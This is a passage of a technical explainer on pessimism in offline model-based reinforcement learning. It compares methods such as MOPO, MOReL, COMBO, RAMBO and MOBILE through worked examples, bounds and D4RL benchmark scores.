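Suppose the robot can cross a yard by two routes. The discount factor is 0.9, so the effective horizon is 10 steps, and the largest possible reward is 1.5. Route A crosses ground much like that in the log. The model predicts a reward of 1.0 per step, which is about right, and u is 0.05. Route B crosses rubble that the log barely covers. The model predicts a reward of 1.5 per step, and u is 0.4, but the robot would keep stumbling and its true return would be only 3.

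Without a penalty, the model's returns are 10 for route A and 15 for route B. The penalized return is ten times the penalized reward per step:

| λ | Route A | Route B | Route chosen | Is B's figure a true lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | B | No |
| 1 | 9.5 | 11 | B | No |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | A | No |
| 3 | 8.5 | 3 | A | Yes, exactly |
| 13.5 | 3.25 | −39 | A | Yes |

With λ = 1, the robot takes route B, over the rubble, and the supposed lower bound of 11 exceeds that route's true return. The robot switches to route A once λ passes about 1.43. At λ = 2 it picks the right route even though the penalized estimate for route B is still more than twice its true return. A penalty can therefore be too small for the proof to hold and still large enough to produce a good policy.

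In the theory, λ is γc = 0.9 × 1.5/0.1 = 13.5. With that value, the bound holds in any environment consistent with u, but the penalty is much larger than this environment requires. If u on route A were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the penalized reward there would fall below zero, and the robot would do better to stand still, provided that standing still earns 0 with no uncertainty. The main theorem gives an even weaker guarantee for route A, 10 − 2 × 13.5 × 0.5 = −3.5, which is less than the robot would earn by standing still.

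Longer horizons make this worse. At γ = 0.99, the same formula gives a λ of 148.5, about a hundred times the largest reward. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper objected that this makes the bound very loose, and blamed the requirement that it hold for all possible value functions.

The proof also takes the reward function as given. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this is true of both MOPO and MOReL, the other main method from 2020. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as one more component of the next state, so that u covers errors in both. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, extended the proof to a learned reward and an imperfect error estimate. Their penalty grows as the predicted next state and action become rarer in the data, according to an estimate of the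 data's density. Their lower bound subtracts an extra

(γcε_approx + λε_density + ε_reward)/(1−γ)

Here ε_reward is the largest error in the predicted reward, ε_density is the largest error in the logarithm of the estimated density, and ε_approx is model error that the penalty doesn't account for. In the two-route example, with λ = 13.5, a reward error of 0.1 lowers the bound by 1, while a log-density error of 0.1 lowers it by 13.5, which is nearly the highest possible return. So the guarantee is of little use unless the uncertainty estimate is very accurate.

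### MOReL: stop the rollout instead

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different form of pessimism at the same time. It divides all state-action pairs into "known" and "unknown". For a known pair, the policy gets the ordinary reward and moves to the next state the model predicts. An unknown pair sends the policy to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

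The theory counts a state and action as known only if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality is guaranteed to be at most some small α. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks on the same data and measured the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

disc(s, a) = the maximum over i and j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

A step counts as unknown if this distance is above a chosen threshold. In the earlier example of five networks predicting forward speed, the distance is 0.02 for a step of slow walking and 2.2 for a step of the lurch, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

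With κ equal to the largest reward r_max, and leaving out a term for errors in the learned starting states, MOReL's guarantee has two halves:

η̃(π) ≤ η(π) + 2γr_max α/(1−γ)²

η̃(π) ≥ η(π) − 2γr_max α/(1−γ)² − (2r_max/(1−γ)) × average of γ^T

Here η̃ is the return in the model with the HALT state, and T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair in the real environment. The upper limit restricts how much any policy's return in this model can exceed its real return. But it still allows for the model's remaining errors on known state-action pairs, which compound. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and α = 0.01, this allowance is 198, the same as in MBPO's bound.

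The lower limit shows how much return MOReL's caution can lose. The caution matters most for the best real policy, which MOReL will underrate if that policy soon enters unknown territory. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 times r_max. If the best policy enters unknown territory after 100 steps, that adds as much as 73 times r_max to the possible shortfall. If it does so after 500 steps, that adds at most 1.3 times r_max.

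Some of this loss is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues proved that in some environments, every offline algorithm falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to the share of time the best policy spends on states and actions missing from the data. They describe MOReL as optimal up to logarithmic factors, but at γ = 0.99 its worst-case loss bound is about 37 times the unavoidable loss in their formula.

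Their experiments fit the first half of the guarantee. They trained policies on data from partly trained robots in four MuJoCo tasks, and the return in the pessimistic model never rose substantially above the return in the real environment. Without the HALT state, the policies at first did about as well as those from earlier model-free methods. After a few hundred updates, their real return dropped on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d (a two-legged walker), as expected if they were exploiting the model. With HALT, the real return kept rising almost steadily.

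MOReL's performance still depended on the data. On Walker2d, it reached a return of 3,709 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,290 with the same amount of random data. Returns were also lower with random data on the other three tasks.

### Hard and soft penalties

MOReL's cutoff is a hard penalty, while MOPO's subtraction is a soft one. In the two-route example, any threshold between 0.05 and 0.4 makes route B unknown. On route B, the robot would then earn 1.5 on its first step and −1.5 on each later step, for a return of −12, while route A would keep its full 10. With a threshold of 0.5, both routes would be known, and route B would appear to earn 15. MOReL therefore leaves good routes unpenalized but does not protect against errors just below the threshold.

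Yu and colleagues argue for the soft penalty because a policy may need to take a few risky steps before returning to familiar states. If a robot has to cross one unfamiliar doorsill to reach a well-mapped hallway, MOPO penalizes it for one or two steps, while MOReL ends the rollout at the sill. In the *MOReL* reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer similarly said it would be more natural to increase the penalty with uncertainty than to treat all unknown actions alike. Another called the threshold ad hoc and worried that a badly chosen value could make the method unstable.

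The case for a hard cutoff is that uncertainty estimates are least reliable far from the data. A soft penalty based on those estimates has to be about the right size, or the false reward will outweigh it, as it did on route B with λ = 1. A cutoff only requires the estimate to exceed a threshold. It also prevents the policy from collecting any reward later in the rollout.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by ending a rollout when even the most plausible next state its model can find looks implausible, and applying a soft penalty everywhere else. Its bound on the shortfall from the best policy adds the uncertainty that the best policy accumulates near the data to (2r_max/(1−γ)) times the probability that the best policy ever leaves that region. At γ = 0.99, each percentage point of that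 probability adds 2r_max to the bound.

Fang and colleagues' method needs its uncertainty estimate to be valid only near the data, a much weaker requirement than MOPO's. The benchmark gain is small, though. The method averaged 80.8 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, against 80.0 for an earlier method in their comparison that used only a soft penalty.

### The version of MOPO that Yu and colleagues tested

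Since no admissible error estimator was available, Yu and colleagues used the predicted variances of a probabilistic ensemble. They trained seven networks, kept the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions, and set

u(s, a) = the maximum over the five networks of ‖Σ_i(s, a)‖

where Σ_i contains the standard deviations that network i predicts for the next state and reward. They chose the maximum instead of the average to be more cautious.

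The rest of the algorithm is close to MBPO with no new data, except that it subtracts λu from each predicted reward. Real transitions make up 5% of each training batch, but including them hardly matters. When Yu and colleagues removed them from MBPO's batches, performance improved on 6 of the 12 datasets and stayed within one standard deviation on 9.

For most datasets they tried rollout lengths of 1 and 5 and penalty coefficients λ of 1 and 5, then reported the combination with the best final performance. Two datasets did better with other coefficients, 0.5 and 2. All these coefficients are far below what the theory requires. An expert on HalfCheetah gets a reward of about 12 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the formula would give a λ of at least 1,200. The comparison is only approximate, because the theoretical u is a distance between distributions and the practical one is a standard deviation.

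### Results on recorded locomotion data

The table gives D4RL scores. The imitation column is for a policy that copies the recorded actions. The MOReL scores come from Kidambi and colleagues, and the others from Yu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Imitation | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 2.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| Hopper random | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
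| Walker2d random | 9.8 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 36.1 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| Hopper medium | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 11.3 | 22.2 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
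| Hopper medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |
| Average | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

MOPO beat unpenalized MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. Its largest gain was on HalfCheetah medium-expert, where it scored 63.3 and MBPO scored 9.7. Several of the other gains are well within the variation between training runs. On Walker2d medium, for example, MOPO scored 17.8 with a standard deviation of 19.3, and MBPO scored 12.7 with a standard deviation of 7.6.

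The exception is Hopper medium-expert, where the score fell from 56.0 without the penalty to 23.7 with it, while imitation scored 111.9. A guarantee that the policy will do about as well as the recorded behavior should have ruled out this result. Either the penalty didn't cover the model's errors, or the recorded behavior itself had a high penalty, or training didn't find the best policy in the penalized model.

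MOPO was also weak on the medium datasets. BRAC-v, a model-free method that keeps the policy close to the data, scored 81.3 on Walker2d medium. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these datasets vary too little for a model to learn from.

MOReL did better than MOPO on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets and worse on all four HalfCheetah ones. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, while Tumay and colleagues note that HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length. A hard cutoff like MOReL's may suit tasks in which one bad step ends the episode. But MOReL also trained its policies with a different algorithm from MOPO's, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the cutoff.

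MOPO's low average also depends on which results are used. Fang and colleagues report an average of 70.3 on datasets with the same names, including 81.6 on Hopper medium-expert. *VIPO* (2025) also takes its MOPO scores from a 2023 paper by Sun and colleagues rather than from the original paper. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) reports a separate reimplementation of MOPO with results similar to or better than the original on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

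In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) explain why such numbers are hard to compare. Many offline methods are tuned by testing policies in the real environment, which a true offline user can't do, and the amount of testing differs between papers. Model-based methods have also often relied on the benchmark's hand-written rule for when an episode ends. On a task like Hopper, this rule specifies which states count as a fall, so the model doesn't have to learn that from data.

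### Two tasks that require leaving the data

Yu and colleagues designed two more tasks in which copying the data can't succeed. In halfcheetah-jump, the data came from a HalfCheetah learning to run, and they recalculated the rewards to favor height as well as speed. In ant-angle, the data came from an Ant learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward was for running at a 30-degree angle.

Under the new rewards, the best recorded episode of halfcheetah-jump scored 1,809. MOPO averaged 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,070 for the best model-free method. On ant-angle, the best recorded episode scored 2,312 and MOPO averaged 2,531. MBPO scored 14, but BRAC-v reached 2,333, so MOPO's lead over methods that stay near the data was small.

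The halfcheetah-jump result is the clearest evidence that training with a penalized model can produce useful behavior beyond the data, but there are limits to how far beyond. When Yu and colleagues changed the Ant's target angle to 45 degrees, MOPO's average return was 2,571, below the best recorded episode's 3,169. At 60 degrees it did no better than the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

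In both tasks, Yu and colleagues generated the rollouts with random actions instead of the policy's own, because this worked better. They suggest that random actions explore unfamiliar states more thoroughly. Using random actions also moves the experiments further from the theory, in which ε_u measures uncertainty along the policy's own path.

To find out which penalty worked best, they compared several on two of the D4RL datasets and the two new tasks. These are average returns, not D4RL scores:

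| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Model's true error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

Ensemble disagreement here means the largest distance between one network's predicted mean and the average of all the means. As a penalty, it worked as well as the predicted standard deviation on the D4RL data and somewhat worse on the new tasks. Averaging the networks' standard deviations instead of taking the largest made no clear difference on halfcheetah-jump.

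Removing the penalty ruined the policy on ant-angle but changed nothing on HalfCheetah medium-replay. The unpenalized result on halfcheetah-jump is less informative than it looks, because its standard deviation was 5,625 and MBPO, which also has no penalty, scored 2,971.

The penalty based on the model's true error was meant to show the best that any estimate could achieve. Its return was 9% higher than the rough estimate's on HalfCheetah medium-replay but slightly lower on halfcheetah-jump. Yu and colleagues take these small gaps as a sign that their estimate is good, but the gaps could also be small because the penalty helps for some reason other than tracking the model's error.

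### The gap between the proof and the algorithm

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical u has no theoretical guarantee. They treat λ as a setting to tune, which should be larger if u underestimates the true error and smaller if u overestimates it. An offline user cannot directly tell which is the case.

Even a perfect estimate of d would be useless on these benchmarks. MuJoCo's transitions are deterministic, so each state and action leads to a single next state. MOPO's networks predict normal distributions, and the distance d between a normal distribution and a single point is always 2, the maximum, however narrow and well centered the distribution. An admissible u would therefore have to be at least 2 everywhere, and the smallest one would penalize slow walking as much as the lurch. The version of the bound that uses physical distance between states can avoid this problem, but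 it depends on the unknown constant L.

The NeurIPS reviewer who criticized the loose bound raised a more basic objection to the standard deviation. A network's predicted variance mainly represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, while policies exploit epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. An average return already accounts for randomness, so there is little reason to penalize that randomness. In a deterministic simulator, the correct aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

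As the reviewer recognized, a trained network won't output a variance of exactly zero. The variance also grows where the network's predictions miss the recorded outcome, so it can reveal motions in the data that the network fits poorly, such as a foot striking the ground. But the lurch lies outside the data, so its variance is still arbitrary, and even the largest of the five variances might be low.

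Another reviewer wrote that without the theory behind it, MOPO is a regularization method that happened to work. The meta-review of Yu and colleagues' paper called this gap the paper's most important limitation but recommended acceptance for the strength of the experiments and the novelty of the proof. The reviewer who raised the point about aleatoric uncertainty suggested that MOPO still outperformed MBPO either because something other than the mechanism in the theory was helping or because the benchmarks were a poor test of offline reinforcement learning.

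## What other ways are there to make model rollouts pessimistic?

MOPO and MOReL apply pessimism through the reward. Other methods apply it through the critic's estimate of long-term value, the dynamics model, the length of the rollouts, or the weight given to model-generated data in training. Several began as attempts to avoid the error estimate that MOPO's proof requires, which no offline algorithm has. But most of the highest-scoring methods on D4RL estimate uncertainty in some way.

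### Lower values for imagined data

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, found that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be inaccurate, especially when a task calls for behavior that the data don't contain. COMBO therefore leaves the reward alone and acts on the critic, Q(s, a). Ordinary training moves Q toward a target, the reward plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state and action. COMBO minimizes

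β × (average Q over imagined pairs − average Q over recorded pairs) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The first term, weighted by β, pushes Q down on the state-action pairs that the policy reaches in the model and up on the pairs in the dataset. The second term is the ordinary loss, computed on a mixture in which a fraction f of the data is real.

In a small environment, where the critic can store a separate value for every pair, the solution is easy to write down. Let ρ be a pair's share of the imagined data and d its share of the recorded data. If the same policy generates all the rollouts, setting the derivative to zero gives

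Q(s, a) = target − β(ρ − d) / (f d + (1 − f)ρ)

So COMBO applies something like a reward penalty that depends on how much more often a pair appears in model rollouts than in the log. For a pair that isn't in the log, d is 0 and the penalty is β/(1 − f), or 2β if half the data are real. The lurch gets this penalty, and so does a brisk trot that the model predicts perfectly. A neural network can't set each value separately, so in practice a trot that resembles the recorded walk will probably lose less value.

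Yu and colleagues proved that, if β is large enough, COMBO optimizes a lower bound on the policy's real return. To choose β and f without testing any policy in the real environment, they trained with several settings and kept the one with the lowest value of the bracketed term. In their comparison, COMBO had the best score on 9 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets.

### Penalize disagreement about value

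COMBO's penalty ignores what the model predicts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bring the predictions back in with a method called MOBILE. Each network i in the ensemble predicts its own next state s′ᵢ, and the critic turns each prediction into a separate target:

targetᵢ = r + γ × average Q(s′ᵢ, a′)

where a′ is the policy's next action. MOBILE subtracts λ times the standard deviation of these targets from the value that the critic learns.

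Penalizing the standard deviation of the critic's values differs from penalizing ordinary ensemble disagreement when the networks disagree about something unimportant. Suppose five networks differ by several centimeters on where the robot's raised foot will be, but the critic values the five predicted states at 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61. The standard deviation is 0.6, so the penalty is small. At another step, the networks differ by only a few degrees on the robot's tilt, but three of the predicted states are recoverable and worth 60, while two are the start of a fall and worth 0. The standard deviation is 29, so the penalty is much larger.

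This is closer to what MOPO's proof requires. In the telescoping lemma, a prediction error matters only through its effect on the real value of the next state. MOPO could only bound that effect crudely, while MOBILE estimates it with the learned critic. But the critic learns partly from the same model's rollouts, so it can misjudge a state's value, and the targets can all be wrong even when they agree. Sun and colleagues report that MOBILE's estimate was significantly closer to the true error in the targets than the alternatives tested, and that MOBILE outperformed earlier methods on most tasks in the offline benchmarks D4RL and NeoRL.

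*VIPO* uses value estimates to improve the model. It trains the model to predict the recorded next states and to match the value of the recorded behavior estimated from the data. This prioritizes reducing errors that affect returns, which training on one-step prediction error alone doesn't do.

### Train the model to expect worse

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, put the pessimism into the dynamics. They start from a game between the policy and the model:

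maximize over policies the minimum over plausible models of η̂(π)

A model counts as plausible if, on the recorded data, its predictions stay close to those of the best-fitting model, as measured by squared total variation distance averaged over the dataset. Elsewhere, a plausible model can predict anything. With high probability, the real dynamics are among the plausible models, in which case the worst plausible return can't exceed the real one. This gives a lower bound like MOPO's without a separate error estimate.

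Nobody knows how to find the exact worst model for a neural network, so RAMBO approximates it. It first fits an ensemble in the usual way and then alternates between two updates. The policy trains on short rollouts, as in MBPO. The model then takes a step to reduce

ω × (policy's value in the model) − average log-probability of the recorded transitions

where ω is a small weight, usually 0.0003. The first part makes the policy's prospects worse, and the second keeps the model faithful to the data.

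Suppose that for one step of the lurch, the model gives equal odds to two next states, which the critic values at 50 and 30, for an average of 40. The first part of RAMBO's loss lowers the probability of the state worth 50 and raises that of the state worth 30, in proportion to how far each is from the average. For a step of slow walking, a change like this would make the recorded outcome less likely, and the second part of the loss would counteract it. No recorded transitions constrain the model's predictions for the lurch, so its predicted outcomes get steadily worse until the policy stops using it.

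Dann and colleagues describe a game in which a policy searches for the model's errors and new data is used to make the model more accurate. RAMBO has no new data, and its adversarial updates are designed to make the model less accurate outside the dataset.

RAMBO may have an advantage over COMBO because it introduces pessimism gradually. Rigter and colleagues compared the two on a toy task with a single decision and data covering several separate ranges of actions. COMBO's critic had false peaks throughout training, and the policy could get stuck on one. RAMBO's critic was optimistic at first, which gave the policy time to move past them. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41, a small but statistically significant difference.

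RAMBO averaged 68.9 on the D4RL locomotion datasets, and 57.9 with the adversarial updates switched off and the rollout lengths unchanged. This drop supports the method, but Rigter and colleagues also found that some datasets did best with ω set to 0, and the 68.9 average includes those runs. They picked the best of three settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment. When they used an offline rule to pick instead, the average was 65.5.

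### How worst cases turn into penalties

RAMBO approximately solves a *robust* Markov decision process, or robust MDP, in which a policy's score is its return under the worst dynamics in some set. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2026) shows how robust MDPs connect the different kinds of pessimism.

At the strict end, the set contains every reward an unrecorded state-action pair could produce, and any such pair leads to a state with no way out. The worst case is then a reward of −r_max forever, which gives a value of −r_max/(1−γ). MOReL's HALT state gives unknown pairs this same value when κ = r_max. Ni and colleagues show that the same set describes many model-free methods, in which a policy's value can depend only on actions in the data.

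Uncertainty penalties come from a softer version. Imagine an opponent who can replace the true dynamics m* with any other dynamics m, but pays α for each unit of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. (This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate.) For a single step, the opponent's best result is

min over m of [average V(s′) under m + α × KL(m‖m*)] = −α log(average of e^(−V(s′)/α) under m*)

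and for large α this is approximately

average V(s′) − (variance of V(s′)) / (2α)

The opponent therefore lowers the policy's value by about as much as a penalty on the variance of future value would. When α is small, the opponent loses little by distorting the model, so the equivalent penalty is large.

Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 6 with equal probability, so the average is 8 and the variance is 4. With α = 10, the opponent shifts the probability of the worse state from 50% to about 60%, and the exact formula gives 7.80. The approximation, 8 − 4/20, also gives 7.80. With α = 2, the exact value is 7.13 and the approximation is 7.00.

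The result has the same form as MOBILE's penalty, except that it uses a variance instead of a standard deviation. But this variance is aleatoric, so the penalty would be zero in MuJoCo, which is deterministic. Ni and colleagues note that practical methods replace the true dynamics with an ensemble, whose variance also includes epistemic uncertainty.

With that substitution, the opponent can be read as choosing how much weight to give each network. Where the networks' predictions differ, it shifts weight toward those that predict the worst outcomes. If they all predict that the lurch will succeed, none is pessimistic, so the penalty vanishes. A RAMBO-style opponent can still act in this case because it can change the networks themselves.

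### End the rollout where the model is unsure

A method can also end a rollout when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. MOReL gives a large negative reward at that point, but many later methods add no penalty and let the critic estimate the rest of the return. Stopping without a penalty keeps the policy from training on later steps, where the model's errors have had time to build up, but it doesn't lower the value of any state or action, and it relies on the critic's estimate for the last state being accurate.

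Frauenknecht and colleagues justify this with a bound on the gap between imagined and real returns. The bound depends on rollout length and on the largest model error in the region where the rollouts stay, so keeping rollouts inside an accurate region is an alternative to making all of them short.

Most methods that cut rollouts short use both an uncertainty threshold and a maximum length. TATU, an offline method described by Ni and colleagues, stops a rollout when uncertainty passes half the largest value found in the dataset, or after 5 steps. MOPP, another offline method, sets the threshold at the 85th percentile of uncertainty in the dataset and the limit at 16 steps. MACURA, which collects new data as it learns, uses the 95th percentile of uncertainty at the first imagined step and a limit of 10 steps.

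In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) aim for much longer rollouts. They attribute part of the difficulty to the way MBPO and most later methods draw each next state from a randomly chosen network. If the networks disagree, switching between them adds randomness that the real environment doesn't have, so over many steps the imagined states spread out much more than real ones would.

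Their method, Infoprop, tries to remove this extra randomness and to keep track of how much the model's errors have corrupted the rollout. For each component of the state, network b predicts a mean μ_b and a variance σ_b². Infoprop then takes these steps:

1. Combine the predictions into one. The combined variance is σ̄² = 1/(average of 1/σ_b²), and the combined mean is μ̄ = σ̄² × (average of μ_b/σ_b²), so networks that predict less randomness count for more.
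2. Measure the disagreement around the combined mean: σ_Δ² = average of (μ_b − μ̄)².
3. Draw a state ŝ from a random network, as MBPO would, and treat it as a noisy reading of the real next state. With K = σ̄²/(σ̄² + σ_Δ²), the best estimate of the real state has mean μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄) and variance (1 − K)σ̄².
4. Calculate the entropy of this estimate, which measures in bits how uncertain the real state still is. This is the information lost at this step.
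5. End the rollout if the loss at this step is above one limit, or if the total loss since the start is above another. Otherwise, draw the next state from the estimate and continue.

If the networks agree exactly, K is 1 and the reading ŝ identifies the real state with no loss. If they disagree widely, K is close to 0 and ŝ carries almost no information about the real state, so Infoprop draws from the combined prediction instead. In both cases, the states it draws have overall variance σ̄², without the extra spread from disagreement.

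The five networks from the earlier example illustrate the loss. They predicted speeds from 0.29 to 0.31 meters per second for a step of slow walking, and from 0.4 to 2.6 for the lurch. Suppose every network also predicts a standard deviation of 0.05. The uncertainty that remains after the reading then has a standard deviation of 0.006 for the slow walk and 0.05 for the lurch, a difference of 3 bits. A limit between the two losses would let the slow walk continue and end the lurch.

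But the remaining variance can never be larger than σ̄², however much the networks disagree. If each network had predicted a standard deviation of 0.005 for the lurch, the remaining uncertainty would also be about 0.005, and the lurch would appear to lose less information than the slow walk. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the predicted variances aren't too small wherever they use the model, but this assumption can fail far from the data.

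After each round of model training, Infoprop calculates the loss for every recorded transition and uses these losses to set its limits. The limit for a single step is the 99th percentile of the losses, and the limit for a rollout's total loss is 100 times the 1st percentile. A rollout can last about 100 steps if every prediction is as good as the model's best, but only about 20 if the typical loss is five times as large. Each component of the state has its own limits, and crossing any of them ends the rollout.

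Frauenknecht and colleagues added Infoprop to MBPO and used the same settings for all their MuJoCo tasks. On Hopper, rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed close to the real distribution of states, while MBPO's 11-step rollouts spread widely. Infoprop's policies did as well as or better than MACURA's and clearly better than MBPO's. They also beat SAC's with a fraction of the real data.

The exception was Humanoid, a simulated human body with many joints, on which learning was unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues think this is probably because the critic overfits, which other work has also reported when training on high-quality imagined data. So more accurate rollouts don't guarantee a better policy. The policy also collected new data during these experiments, so they don't show how well Infoprop would work offline.

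When the agent can collect new data, model uncertainty can also guide exploration. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use ensemble disagreement to exclude unreliable rollouts from policy training, but they also reward the agent for visiting uncertain situations in the real environment. The data it collects there make the model reliable over a wider region. Their method outperformed earlier ones on benchmarks that included Atari games and a driving simulator.

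### Give uncertain data less weight

A threshold treats a transition just below it as fully reliable and one just above it as worthless. Weighting avoids this jump. In Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, each imagined transition gets the weight

w = 1/(σ + 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted next state and reward, averaged over their components. The weight multiplies the transition's squared error in the critic's loss. Real transitions have a weight of 1. With σ = 0.01, an imagined transition counts for 99% as much as a real one, and with σ = 0.8 it still counts for 56%.

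Unlike the other methods, weighting isn't pessimism in the strict sense. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that positive weights don't change the value that minimizes the critic's loss. They consider this an advantage, because the weights reduce the influence of noisy data without biasing the result. But if every transition involving the lurch is imagined and leads to predicted success, the critic can still learn a high value for the lurch, only more slowly. The weights help when reliable and unreliable data affect the same part of the network, but not where all the data are unreliable.

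That may be acceptable for WIMLE, which keeps collecting real data. WIMLE also uses a type of model that can represent distinct outcomes. When a foot may either slip or grip, a network that predicts a single normal distribution tends to put its mean between the two outcomes, where the real foot never ends up. WIMLE's networks instead take random noise as an extra input. For each recorded outcome, training generates several predictions from different noise and adjusts only the closest one, so the network can learn to produce both slipping and gripping.

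Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested WIMLE on 40 simulated control tasks with rollouts of up to 8 steps. It solved 8 of the 14 humanoid robot tasks in HumanoidBench, while two strong model-free methods, BRO and SimbaV2, solved 4 and 5. On a humanoid running task, it improved data efficiency by more than 50% over the best competitor. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the new type of model and the weighting.

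*Puzzle it Out* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies weighting to offline learning with several cooperating agents, where ensembles take a lot of computation because the model has to predict everything that all the agents do. Its model, LOGO, first predicts what each agent will observe next and then combines these local predictions into a prediction of the whole state. A separate network predicts the whole state directly. LOGO uses the gap between the two predictions as its uncertainty estimate and samples imagined data with a large gap less often. On average, this has the same effect as giving those data a smaller weight in the loss.

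One of their comparisons shows why the quality of the model matters. MACQL, a model-free method, scored 16.81 alone. Adding imagined data from MAMBA, an earlier multi-agent model, lowered its score to 15.63, while adding data from LOGO raised it to 19.13. LOGO also outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks across eight scenarios. But as with an ensemble, LOGO's two predictions can agree and both be wrong, so its uncertainty estimate can miss errors.

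### How the methods score on D4RL

Ni and colleagues compiled average scores over the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets:

| Method | Main source of caution or accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VIPO | Model trained to match values learned from data | 83.6 |
| SUMO | Uncertainty from distance to the nearest recorded data | 81.5 |
| ADMPO | Model that can predict several steps at once | 81.0 |
| MoMo | Uncertainty from an energy-based model | 80.9 |
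| MOBILE | Penalty on disagreement about value | 80.0 |
| LEQ | Critic that gives extra weight to low estimates | 76.9 |
| MOPO | Penalty on predicted standard deviation | 70.3 |
| RAMBO | Model trained adversarially | 68.9 |
| COMBO | Lower values for imagined data | 66.8 |

For comparison, the model-free methods CQL and EDAC average 61.6 and 76.0. Fang and colleagues' method averages 80.8, which leaves the ranking of the top methods unchanged. Ni and colleagues' own method has no explicit pessimism and averages 80.1.

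These scores use a newer version of the datasets, so they aren't comparable with those in MOPO's original paper, where it averaged 36.7. But the version can't explain the whole difference, because Rigter and colleagues also label their comparison as using the newer version, and their average for MOPO is about 34. On Hopper medium-expert, they report 3.3 for MOPO, while Ni and colleagues report 81.6. The implementation or the tuning must account for much of this gap.

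RAMBO and COMBO's original lead over MOPO is weak evidence for abandoning uncertainty estimates. In Rigter and colleagues' table, RAMBO scores twice as high as MOPO and COMBO nearly twice as high, but in Ni and colleagues' table, MOPO is slightly ahead of both. RAMBO and COMBO might also improve with more tuning, so the second table doesn't show that MOPO is the better method.

Older tables can also mix dataset versions. The MOReL scores in Rigter and colleagues' comparison probably come from the older version, because on all 12 datasets they match the scores that Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020. The top five methods in Ni and colleagues' table differ by only 3.6 points at most, and Ni and colleagues say that they and the methods they compare against tune by testing in the real environment.

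Averages across datasets also obscure where the methods still do poorly. VIPO averages about 114 on the three medium-expert datasets, above the expert level, but only 32 on the three random ones. Pessimistic model-based methods have often failed completely on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must get through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. In Rigter and colleagues' comparison, MOPO and MOReL scored 0 on all six AntMaze datasets and RAMBO averaged 11, while IQL, a model-free method, averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies are too aggressive and run into walls, which would mean that the penalties aren't preventing exploitation there. LEQ, whose critic gives more weight to its lower estimates, has since reached 64.9, the best model-based result in Ni and colleagues' comparison.

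## Does ensemble disagreement show where the model is wrong?

Ensemble disagreement identifies the worst predictions fairly well, as long as the model works with physical states, such as joint angles and speeds, and is large enough to represent the real dynamics. It estimates the size of the errors poorly and misses errors that all the networks share. In models that work on images, disagreement can fall during a rollout while the error keeps growing.

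### Five ways to measure uncertainty

Suppose three networks predict the walking robot's forward speed after the same action. Their means are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 meters per second, and their predicted standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Different methods turn these six numbers into a single uncertainty in different ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | largest of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 |
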